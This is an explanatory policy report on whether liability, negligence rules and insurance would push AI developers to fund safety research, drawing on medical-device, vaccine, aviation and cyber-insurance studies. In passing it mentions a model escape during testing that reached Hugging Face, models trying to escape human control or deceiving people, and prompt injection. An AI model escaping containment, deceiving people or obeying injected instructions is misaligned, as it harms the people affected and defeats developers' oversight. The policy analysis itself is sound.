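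An insurer could also reduce its claims by lobbying for weaker liability. Trout replies that plaintiffs' lawyers lobby in the other direction, and that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. He also cites a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. This is somewhat reassuring, but an insurer whose only customers were AI developers might share their interests more closely than a general insurer does. The government might also fail to build its own expertise if insurers already seem to be supervising AI developers. Trout accepts this danger, though he thinks the threat of public regulation can make private supervision work better.

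### What cyber insurers achieved

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used cyber insurance as a warning in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Trout, they expect insurers to find it very hard to tell one AI developer's risk from another's, and they expect premiums to depend mainly on easily checked facts, such as the size of the business and the industry that uses its products.

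*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, describes how cyber insurers give customers lengthy questionnaires about security and charge lower premiums to companies with good safeguards. Some insurers only cover companies that use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. According to the article, these demands have improved security across many businesses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) also found that negotiating a policy can give a company's security staff more influence over its other executives.

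It is much harder to show that these demands reduced losses. According to the same memo, insurance does not cover most of the damage that hackers do, and the lessons insurers learn have not reached wider security practice. A falling loss ratio is not enough to show that security improved, because the ratio also falls when insurers raise their prices. If premiums rose by half and claims stayed the same, a loss ratio of 90% would drop to 60%. Semafor reports that insurers responded to their losses by raising premiums, narrowing cover and using better data. A better test would compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, as Boomhower did with Texas drillers and their bonds.

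Missing data is one reason for the slow progress. Most companies did not have to report attacks such as ransomware, and many did not disclose them, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Early policies therefore covered mainly data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. An insurer that knows about only some attacks cannot easily tell which safeguards prevent them. AI developers have the same reasons not to disclose incidents, which strengthens the case for the CSIS database if reporting is compulsory.

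Trout has two replies to Schwarcz and Wolff. The first is that even a crude premium that rises with the size of a developer's business would discourage the developer from expanding too fast, which he thinks competition is pushing AI companies to do. The second is that insurers can require particular safeguards without knowing exactly how much each reduces the risk. For example, they could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads.

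The second reply works best for safeguards that already exist. An insurer can check for multi-factor authentication in minutes, and security experts agree that it helps. No comparable check exists for whether a model would try to escape human control. The cyber insurance checklist may not help much either. According to Hinton, Kenneally says that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents, although her company sells an alternative.

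Harbor is trying to avoid questionnaires. It plans to monitor every AI agent a customer runs and block harmful actions before they happen, Insurance Business reports. This would give an insurer its own record of failures, including those a customer might prefer to hide. But Harbor's customers are companies that use agents. To learn as much about an accident like the Hugging Face attack, an insurer would need the same access inside a developer's laboratory, before the model had any customers.

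## Whether liability has increased or reduced research in other industries

In theory, the threat of damages gives companies a reason to fund safety research, but many businesses say it makes them less willing to develop anything new. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) quotes the management scholar Michael Porter, who wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Companies made a similar complaint when the European Union set out to extend its product liability rules to AI. Most of the evidence on how liability affects innovation comes from manufacturing, especially medical devices, where lawsuits have been common for decades.

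### Research spending in American manufacturing

The early case studies that Litan and Huber collected in *The Liability Maze* suggest that liability hampered innovation in many sectors. In others it led to safety improvements, though perhaps fewer than vigilant regulation would have produced.

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They found that higher liability costs went with more research and more new products when those costs were low or moderate, but with less of both when they were very high. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies mainly feared lawsuits over defective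 designs.

The study's main weakness is that it compared different companies instead of following the same ones through a change in the law. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi admits that cause and effect are hard to separate. He and Moore also found that liability costs took a larger share of sales in industries where technology changed quickly. Some of the relationship could therefore come from research raising liability costs, since companies that do a lot of research launch unfamiliar products, which may attract more lawsuits.

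Viscusi and later researchers interpret the same numbers differently. Viscusi stresses the reversal and thinks courts are biased against new kinds of risk. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, which linked limits on liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths in the states that adopted them between 1981 and 2000. Galasso and Luo stress that, for the average company, more liability went with more research. The spending figures cover research of every kind, so neither interpretation shows that the extra research was about safety.

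### How doctors' liability affects device makers

A better test comes from the 25 American states that introduced or removed caps on damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses between 1985 and 2005. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, compared medical device patents in these states with those elsewhere, before and after each change. Inventors applied for about 14% fewer device patents when a cap was in force, or about four fewer a year in a typical state with 28.

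The caps affected device makers mainly through their customers, doctors. Federal law already protected many manufacturers from state lawsuits, but doctors could still face malpractice claims. Even when insurance pays the damages, a claim takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and harms their reputation. Records from one national insurer show that the average doctor spends more than four years of their career with an unresolved claim.

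Galasso and Luo model the doctor's choice with a short formula. A device brings the patient an expected benefit of b and has a probability r of a bad outcome. If a bad outcome costs the doctor H on average in legal trouble, the doctor chooses the device with the highest value of

b − rH

The table applies this to three invented devices.

| Device | Benefit (b) | Risk (r) | Value when H is 0.6 | Value when H is 0.2 |
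| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing device | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| New, more effective but riskier | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| New, less effective but safer | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

In the model, the doctor buys the safer device when liability is high and the more effective one after a cap lowers it. Liability therefore discourages some inventions and encourages others, so it can raise or lower total innovation. If the existing technology is risky enough, lowering liability reduces innovation overall, because more of the possible new devices would be safer than the old one.

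The results fit this explanation. Patents fell most in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and hardly at all in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so the states with caps had not become less inventive overall. Most of the decline came more than five years after a cap, as expected given how long research takes.

Patents are only a rough measure of useful research, however, and caps had no clear effect on the most valuable fifth of patents, judged by citations in later patents. The decline was also concentrated among inventors in the states that passed the caps, and practising doctors accounted for a sizeable part of it. This makes the result harder to apply to AI, because a surgeon may be able to invent a better instrument, but a bank or hospital that had to pay for AI accidents could rarely build the safer model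 it wanted.

### When suppliers and manufacturers leave

In 1990, Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Many suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials to any implant maker.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used patent applications from 1985 to 1995 to measure the effect of liability risk on innovation. They compared implants such as heart valves, excluding jaw and breast implants, with medical devices that stay outside the body. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Patients' loss of confidence in implants does not easily explain this drop, because American firms' patents also fell relative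 to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers.

DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business. A supplier that earned $1 million a year from implant makers but expected $2 million a year in legal costs would stop selling to them, even if the implants were worth $100 million a year to patients. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they helped design or make the implant. Implant patents recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo offer this only as an illustration of what the law may have achieved. They estimate that the missing devices could have cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the cost of injuries those devices might have caused.

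They think AI could have the same problem. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to many industries. If a start-up used the developer's model to give medical advice and went bankrupt after an accident, the patients would probably sue the developer, which might then stop serving health companies. But a developer can do more than DuPont could to prevent the next accident, because it trains the model whose behaviour causes the harm, whereas DuPont had no part in designing Vitek's implants.

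Childhood vaccines went through a similar crisis in the 1980s, when parents sued over injuries they blamed on the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. One manufacturer, Connaught Laboratories, stopped making it because it could not get liability insurance. The resulting shortage left many young children across the United States unprotected for several months. In 1986 Congress created a programme that compensates families from a tax on vaccines, without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Families have to apply to the programme before they can sue.

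Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that three policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. One of the three was the compensation programme, but the other two worked by increasing demand, so the result does not show how much the protection from lawsuits contributed. It suggests that manufacturers will do research without the threat of damages if they expect to sell what they develop.

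The vaccine programme is a less promising model for funding safety research. The tax does not fall when a manufacturer makes a vaccine safer, so, like a flat insurance premium, it does not reward safety improvements. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2011 that families cannot sue a manufacturer for failing to design a safer vaccine. Regulators and public health agencies still have strong reasons to demand safe vaccines, and they can monitor the results in millions of children, but no agency can monitor AI catastrophes in the same way.

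Private aircraft show what can happen when manufacturers pay for accidents they did not cause. Accident rates were falling steadily, but Viscusi reports that victims or their families began to sue after 90% of crashes, even though pilot error caused 85% of them. The average cost of liability insurance rose to $100,000 per plane, and Cessna stopped making private aircraft. Safety research reduces a company's legal costs only if it prevents accidents or helps the company win in court, and if it does neither, leaving the market is cheaper.

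### Whether research moves towards safety

A count of all patents can hide a shift from one kind of research to another. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, looked for such a shift after a scandal over medical scanners. In October 2009, a medical centre in Los Angeles disclosed that wrong settings had exposed more than 200 patients to up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. News coverage of this and other accidents alarmed patients and hospitals. The liability rules did not change, so the study measures how companies respond when people think a product is more dangerous, rather than when the law becomes stricter.

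Patents on ways to shield patients, control the dose or detect faults more than doubled relative to other patents for the same kinds of machine. Some of the new features were simple alerts. Others used a method of building images that needed much less radiation, but that manufacturers had shelved long before because it was slow and gave poorer pictures. Hospitals performed fewer high-radiation scans and replaced their scanners sooner.

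The comparison might exaggerate the increase if manufacturers moved researchers from the other features to safety. Galasso and Luo therefore also compared the safety patents with technologies that the scandal was less likely to affect, and still found an increase. In their model, fear of a product increases innovation overall when much safer versions are technically possible, and reduces it when products are already about as safe as science allows. Scanner makers already had a safer method available. AI models may have a lot of room for improvement, but their developers do not have a proven method that they could offer when customers ask for safer models.

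In a 2024 study, Galasso and Luo examined lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves. They followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass lawsuits that together included 215,483 cases. While a company was being sued over a product category, its chance of seeking approval for a new product in that category in a given year fell by about 40%, from 37% to about 22%. The decline was about half as large for other companies selling the same type of device.

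The lawsuits lasted seven years on average. Companies may delay launching a better device because victims can use the new design to argue that the old one was defective. But the slowdown did not spread to other kinds of device, and launches returned to their earlier rate about two years after the litigation ended. Patenting did not fall, so companies seem to have continued their research while delaying new products.

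Some of that research was about safety. Companies were more likely to patent safety technology while a lawsuit was under way, and safety made up a larger share of their patents. The increase disappeared when the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo counted a patent as safety-related if its title or abstract contained words such as "safe", "error" or "failure", which is a crude test. Products launched during and after the lawsuits also had fewer reports of death and injury. But nobody knew how many patients had used each device, so some products may have looked safer only because fewer people used them.

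Companies with troubled products might have launched fewer new ones even if nobody had sued. To test this, Galasso and Luo used 5.8 million reports of device problems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept out of its public database between 1999 and 2019. Only public reports made lawsuits more likely, and comparing them with the hidden ones confirmed that litigation slowed the launch of new products. Similarly, if the public could search the AI incident database that CSIS proposes, victims and their lawyers would find it easier to sue, but developers would have more reason not to report incidents.

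Removing the threat of lawsuits has increased launches of medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court shielded manufacturers from many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) reports that approvals then rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. More approvals are good for patients if the new devices are safe enough, but a count of approvals doesn't measure safety.

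A 2023 study by Parker Rogers compares lawsuits with regulation more directly. According to a summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Rogers examined low-risk medical devices, such as hospital beds, after the FDA stopped requiring manufacturers to test them before sale, which exposed the manufacturers to more lawsuits. Patents rose by 50%, more of them dealt with safety, and reports of harm became less frequent. Safety improved most among larger companies, which could not use bankruptcy to escape most of the damages.

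The 50% increase may owe more to cheaper approval than to liability, since both changed at once. The fall in reported harm is better evidence that liability had an effect, because dropping the tests would not by itself make hospital beds safer. The results were less reassuring for higher-risk devices such as spinal implants, which frontier AI resembles more than it does hospital beds. When the FDA moved these devices from strict to moderate testing, patents tripled, but some kinds of harm became more common.

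### How far the results apply to frontier AI

The people injured by medical devices are mostly the patients the devices are meant to help. Those patients, and the doctors and hospitals that choose for them, have their own reasons to prefer safer products, as the scanner scandal showed. People who are harmed by an AI system but are not its customers have no such influence on its developer. The device studies may therefore overstate how much liability would increase safety research without pressure from customers.

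Medical device makers can also learn from frequent reports of failures. The FDA's public database received 10.7 million reports between 1997 and 2020, and about a third involved serious injuries. A company that wants to reduce its legal costs can use these reports to see which parts break and how often. Everyday AI mistakes, such as bad advice from a chatbot, may produce similar records. A developer trying to prevent a catastrophe has no such records, so even with a strong financial incentive, it would have to guess which research to fund.

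The FDA also reviews many devices before anyone can sell them. Most of the device studies therefore measure the effect of adding liability to regulation, which is closer to what van der Merwe and colleagues recommend than to Weil's plan to rely mainly on liability. The studies' method of counting patents would also be difficult to apply to AI, because a developer that finds a better way to control its models may publish it or keep it secret instead of patenting it.

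In these industries, liability seems to have encouraged safety research when companies could afford the expected cost and could reduce it by making better products. Companies withdrew when the cost was very high relative to their earnings, or when they could do little to prevent accidents. Weil's punitive damages could have either effect. In the earlier near-miss example, a developer would expect to pay $100 million a year. If its annual revenue were $10 billion, that would be 1% of revenue, which it could afford while it looked for a safer design. The $80 billion expected cost of a one-in-a-million extinction risk is eight times that revenue, so the developer would probably cancel or delay the release. It would spend more on safety research only if it thought the research could reduce the risk enough to make a later release worthwhile.

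## Which research developers would fund under liability

A developer can reduce the damages it pays in many ways, and research is usually the slowest. Developers also do some safety research without the threat of damages, because customers will pay for the result. Liability can add the most to research that customers won't pay for, which is mainly research on rare catastrophes.

### What customers already pay for

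Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which the industry calls hallucination. This keeps many businesses from using them for work where mistakes are expensive, so a company that fixed it would take customers from its rivals. Trout therefore expects developers to work hard on hallucination, and on other frequent failures that annoy paying customers, regardless of the law.

Halving a model's risk of causing a catastrophe doesn't make it work any better in ordinary use. Buyers can't see the reduction in risk, and they have little reason to pay for it if the likely victims are strangers. Safety research also competes with the next model for money, computers and staff. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, roughly one and a half times its revenue. Trout argues that developers put so much into larger models because the return is reliable.

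This competition for money can lead a developer to pass up safety research that would pay for itself. The $50 million research programme in the earlier example saved the developer $80 million in expected damages, or $1.60 for each dollar spent. If a dollar spent on training the next model brought in $2, and the developer could not raise enough money for both, it would train the model. A start-up that is losing money may have to choose between worthwhile investments in this way, whereas the standard theory of liability assumes that a company makes every investment worth its cost.

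Trout offers some evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks. Journalists have reported that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, or ran them only after releasing the model. OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are more neglected. The effect of a change in wording is weak evidence for that conclusion, and none of the evidence shows how much research would be enough.

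### Research that protects competitors

Some safety work makes small improvements to methods a company already uses. Other work is closer to basic science, such as looking for ways to build a provably safe model. Trout expects companies to do too little basic research, because they have to pay for it up front and competitors can often use the results for free.

Suppose five developers each have a 0.5% chance every year of an accident that does $10 billion of harm, and each could pay for the harm in full. A research project costing $100 million would halve the risk at all five for three years, after which models would have changed too much for the method to work. The project would prevent $375 million of expected harm. But a strictly liable developer would save only its own share, $75 million, so none of the five would fund the project alone.

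The result depends on how many developers there are. If only two companies shared the same total risk, each would save $187.5 million, so either could profitably pay for the whole project, though each would prefer to wait for the other to pay. The evidence that competition reduces this kind of spending is limited. Trout cites one study that found more investment in pollution control where a few firms dominated an industry, and later work that contradicted it.

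Keeping the method secret would not help, because the developer would still save only $75 million. It could try to sell licences, but a rival can hardly judge a safety method without learning how it works, and may then see no need to buy a licence.

Developers have one selfish reason to share. A disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them, as happened to nuclear operators after Three Mile Island. If an accident at a competitor would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, giving the method to its four rivals would save the developer another $30 million over the three years, just enough to make the project worthwhile. This risk does not make a careless competitor more careful, because it has no reason to count the business its rivals would lose.

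### Cheaper ways to reduce damages

Before paying for basic research, a developer would consider measures that work sooner. The table lists the main ones in rough order, starting with those that most directly affect what the developer owes.

| Response | How it reduces expected damages | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal defence | Defeats claims or shrinks awards | Prevents no harm |
| Narrower products | Removes a dangerous use, such as letting an agent send payments | Gives up sales |
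| Staged release | Limits the damage while early users find faults | Delays sales |
| Filters and monitoring | Block harmful requests and catch misbehaviour early | Leave the model's own tendencies unchanged |
| Better containment during tests | Prevents escapes like the one that reached Hugging Face | Does little after release |
| Basic alignment research | Could prevent whole classes of accident | May take years or fail, and helps competitors |

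The cheaper measures also reduce how much research can save. If filters first cut the yearly risk in the earlier example from 1% to 0.5%, the $50 million programme would save $40 million instead of $80 million, and the developer would drop it. That is the right decision if the filters work against every version of the accident, but not if they stop only the small, common versions. A developer that judges the filters by the claims it receives might not notice the difference until a large accident happens.

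The legal rule affects the order. Suppose a developer expects $100 million of claims a year. A legal team would cost $8 million, and new testing that prevents 30% of accidents would cost $20 million. Under strict liability, the lawyers can dispute little except whether the model caused the harm and how bad it was, so they defeat 10% of claims. Under negligence, they can also argue that the company took reasonable care, and they defeat 40%. The table gives the developer's total yearly cost in millions of dollars.

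| Spending | Strict liability | Negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Lawyers only | 98 | 68 |
| Testing only | 90 | 90 |
| Both | 91 | 70 |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for testing rather than lawyers. Under negligence, it hires lawyers and forgoes testing. Because the lawyers defeat some claims, testing would prevent fewer successful ones, which makes it a poor investment.

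These figures assume that the court does not accept the developer's testing as reasonable care. If it did, the developer could spend $20 million and owe nothing, so a negligence rule would encourage testing even more strongly than strict liability does. Strict liability makes developers more likely to fund research into new safeguards, but it also gives them more reason to narrow their products or delay releases.

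In theory, Weil's punitive damages would do the most for research. They would make a developer pay most for the failures that most resemble a catastrophe, so developers would give higher priority to better containment and to work on a model's underlying goals. But the damages would also make lawyers more valuable. A legal team with a one-in-ten chance of defeating the $2 billion award in the earlier example would be worth $200 million once the case began. Developers might also suppress these near misses without making a catastrophe less likely.

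Insurers favour measures they can check, so better containment would earn a discount more easily than alignment research. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), brokers and customers also press insurers to keep their checks light. An insurer can prefer legal defence for the same reason a developer does. Trout cites research on insurance against employment claims, which found that insurers coached employers more on avoiding lawsuits than on improving the workplace.

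### Changes at AI companies so far

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. It is hard to tell how such lawsuits change what developers do. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. But it might have done so without the lawsuit, since the death had received wide press coverage and the Federal Trade Commission had since opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. Even if the lawsuit prompted the controls, they are closer to filters and narrower products than to research.

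The 2026 break-ins are also hard to interpret, because publicity, new bills in Congress and the threat of lawsuits all came within weeks of one another. If a developer has tightened its tests since then, any of the three could be the reason. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. The requests may signal investigations under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

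A convincing test would need a change in liability that affected some developers and not others, like the state damage caps that Galasso and Luo used to study medical devices. It would also need figures on the staff time and computing each company gives to safety research, before and after the change. Without these figures, a developer that moved its researchers from long-term work to filters could appear to have become more careful.

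Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. That is encouraging for the responses in the middle of the list, but in computer security, companies that expect to be sued also respond in other ways.

### When findings become evidence

After a cyberattack, a company usually hires investigators to find out what went wrong. If its lawyers hire them, the findings may stay out of court, because attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice and a related rule protects documents that a party prepares for a lawsuit. But in 2020 a federal court refused to protect an investigators' report on a breach at the bank Capital One.

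*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. One lawyer got written reports about three-quarters of the time before the Capital One ruling, and went without them at least three-quarters of the time afterwards. None of the 23 lawyers always asked for a report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. An investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

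Several lawyers gave the ruling as their reason for writing less down, which is better evidence of a response to liability than anything from the AI companies. Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the company's security had been good, so companies kept the poorest records of the failures they could have learned the most from. Many also avoided written recommendations, because if a company adopted three of nine and was then attacked again, its opponents would have a list of the six it ignored.

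The investigators thought this made companies less safe. Security staff lost a document they could show to executives when asking for money, and new employees had nothing to read. One investigator pointed out that reading 7,000 network addresses aloud doesn't help a client who needs to block them. Even where documents exist, lawyers restrict who can see them, as *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) also found. Insurers lose information too. Schwarcz and Wolff say that an insurer's claims records may not show which safeguards a customer had in place, because the lawyers the insurer supplied did not want anyone to record this.

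Testing before an attack is closer to AI safety research, and the findings on it are more reassuring. Courts rarely keep such tests confidential, but most people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought the fear of creating evidence deterred testing more in theory than in practice. For the company, the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk. However, lawyers did tone down the results, and one told the testers to leave an alarming report as a draft.

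Legal risk may deter AI developers from safety research more easily than it deters companies from testing their own networks, which mainly protects the companies themselves. Research into how a model might harm strangers mainly protects those strangers, so the developer takes the same legal risk for less of the benefit. Safety research also has to be written down, because other researchers can't check or build on a finding that one engineer passed to another by phone.

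Schwarcz and colleagues would make the records of an investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved. In exchange, the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis about the attack. Engineers could then write frankly about what to fix, and victims would still learn what had happened.

This bargain would be harder to strike for AI research. After a hack, how the attackers got in is mostly separate from what the engineers recommend. When a developer discovers that its model deceives people, that discovery is both the research result and the evidence a victim needs to show that the developer knew. A privilege broad enough to encourage the research might also protect a company that read the result and released the model anyway. One compromise would protect the researchers' recommendations and discussions but not their test results.

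Other remedies leave the evidence available but change how it affects the developer's liability. For example, van der Merwe and colleagues propose counting research into risks as evidence of care, or adopting strict liability. Even under strict liability, though, internal findings could help a victim show that a model caused the harm.

A government can also require the disclosure directly. California's S.B. 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large AI companies report the risks of their models and the safeguards they use. Schwarcz and Wolff support this approach, and argue that compulsory reporting of cyberattacks could have begun twenty years earlier if officials had not left the job to insurers and other private companies. But S.B. 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer that feared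 a $100 million judgment might risk the fine instead. Reporting rules also work better for incidents than for research, because officials can't easily tell that a study was never done.

### Who decides what reduces risk

One advantage of liability is that no official has to define safety research. This holds under strict liability if the developer can pay, has no insurance and owes only compensation. A court then assesses the damage, and the developer decides how to avoid causing more. Each addition to this rule requires someone else to judge which safety measures work.

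Under negligence, a court has to decide whether the developer should have done something it didn't do. That can be easier than drafting a tax credit, which requires a definition, written in advance, that covers thousands of projects. By the time of the trial, everyone knows which system failed and how, and experts for each side can argue about one safeguard, such as the way OpenAI isolated its agents.

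The comparison reverses when the missing precaution is research. To win, a victim would have to show that a reasonable developer would have run the project, that it would have succeeded, and that the result would have prevented the accident. No witness can describe the discovery, because nobody made it. By contrast, a tax official only has to decide what a project is about, and a grant panel can fund ten promising projects knowing that most will fail.

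An insurer has to judge safeguards before any accident, as an official would. But the insurer only cares whether a project will reduce claims, which is a more useful question than whether it counts as safety research or also improves the product. The insurer can also revise its view every year and loses money if it is wrong, which is a real advantage over an official when accidents are frequent. If a catastrophe is expected once in a century, though, the insurer may give the wrong discounts for decades without losing anything.

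Juries setting punitive damages would have the hardest task. To apply Weil's formula, they would have to estimate how far the precautions against one accident would also reduce the risk of a much larger one that has never happened. Officials defining safety research and grant panels don't need that estimate, though they would choose better with it.

Liability therefore removes the need to classify research, but only where the developer itself bears the loss. Elsewhere, the question becomes how the research affects risk instead of what its purpose is. That question is harder for companies to game, but answering it takes more knowledge, much of which would have to come from the research itself.

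### Research paid for by insurers

American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars, publishes safety ratings and works on safer technology. It developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did. It also rates headlights, including how much they dazzle other drivers.

Trout explains why insurers filled this gap. A carmaker gains little from headlights that protect drivers in other cars, and hundreds of millions of motorists could never organise to pay for tests. A few large insurers could agree to share the cost, and they save money on claims when cars are safer, whoever built them. Buyers are also more likely to trust insurers' ratings than a manufacturer's. But Trout adds that such cooperation is unusual, because an insurer's competitors can usually benefit from what it pays for.

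An insurer that covered every frontier developer would pay for research that no developer would fund alone. In the example of the five developers, it would expect the $100 million project to save it $375 million in claims over three years. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. He also notes that if cover is compulsory, the insurer need not fear that customers will stop buying insurance once the research has made them safer.

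The insurer's return also depends on the size of the policies. If it covered only the first $2 billion of each $10 billion accident, as under the minimum that Trout proposes, the project would save it $75 million, which is less than the project would cost. It would need to cover about $2.7 billion per developer to break even. The insurer would also have to keep the savings long enough to recover its costs. If regulators made it cut premiums as soon as the risk fell, the developers would receive the benefit while the insurer bore the cost. A mutual avoids this conflict because the developers own it.

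This funding depends on a threat of damages. In comments to a California working group, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. If developers owe no damages, their insurers face no liability claims and have no reason to fund research that would reduce them. Insurers that exclude AI harm from their policies, as many now do, also have no reason to fund it.

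Insurers would also fund a narrower range of research than AI safety may need. The institute's crash tests measure how well existing cars protect people, and the closest equivalent for AI would be independent testing of existing models. Insurers have sometimes spread a known safeguard through an industry. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness about cyberattacks with making multi-factor authentication standard, but engineers had already invented it.

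Trout expects an AI insurer to support tests for dangerous abilities, methods for safely using agents that may not be trustworthy, and possibly interpretability. He does not expect it to pay for research on speculative new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to its customers' current products. That research matters most if today's methods can't be made safe enough, and Trout thinks public grants will still be essential to fund it.
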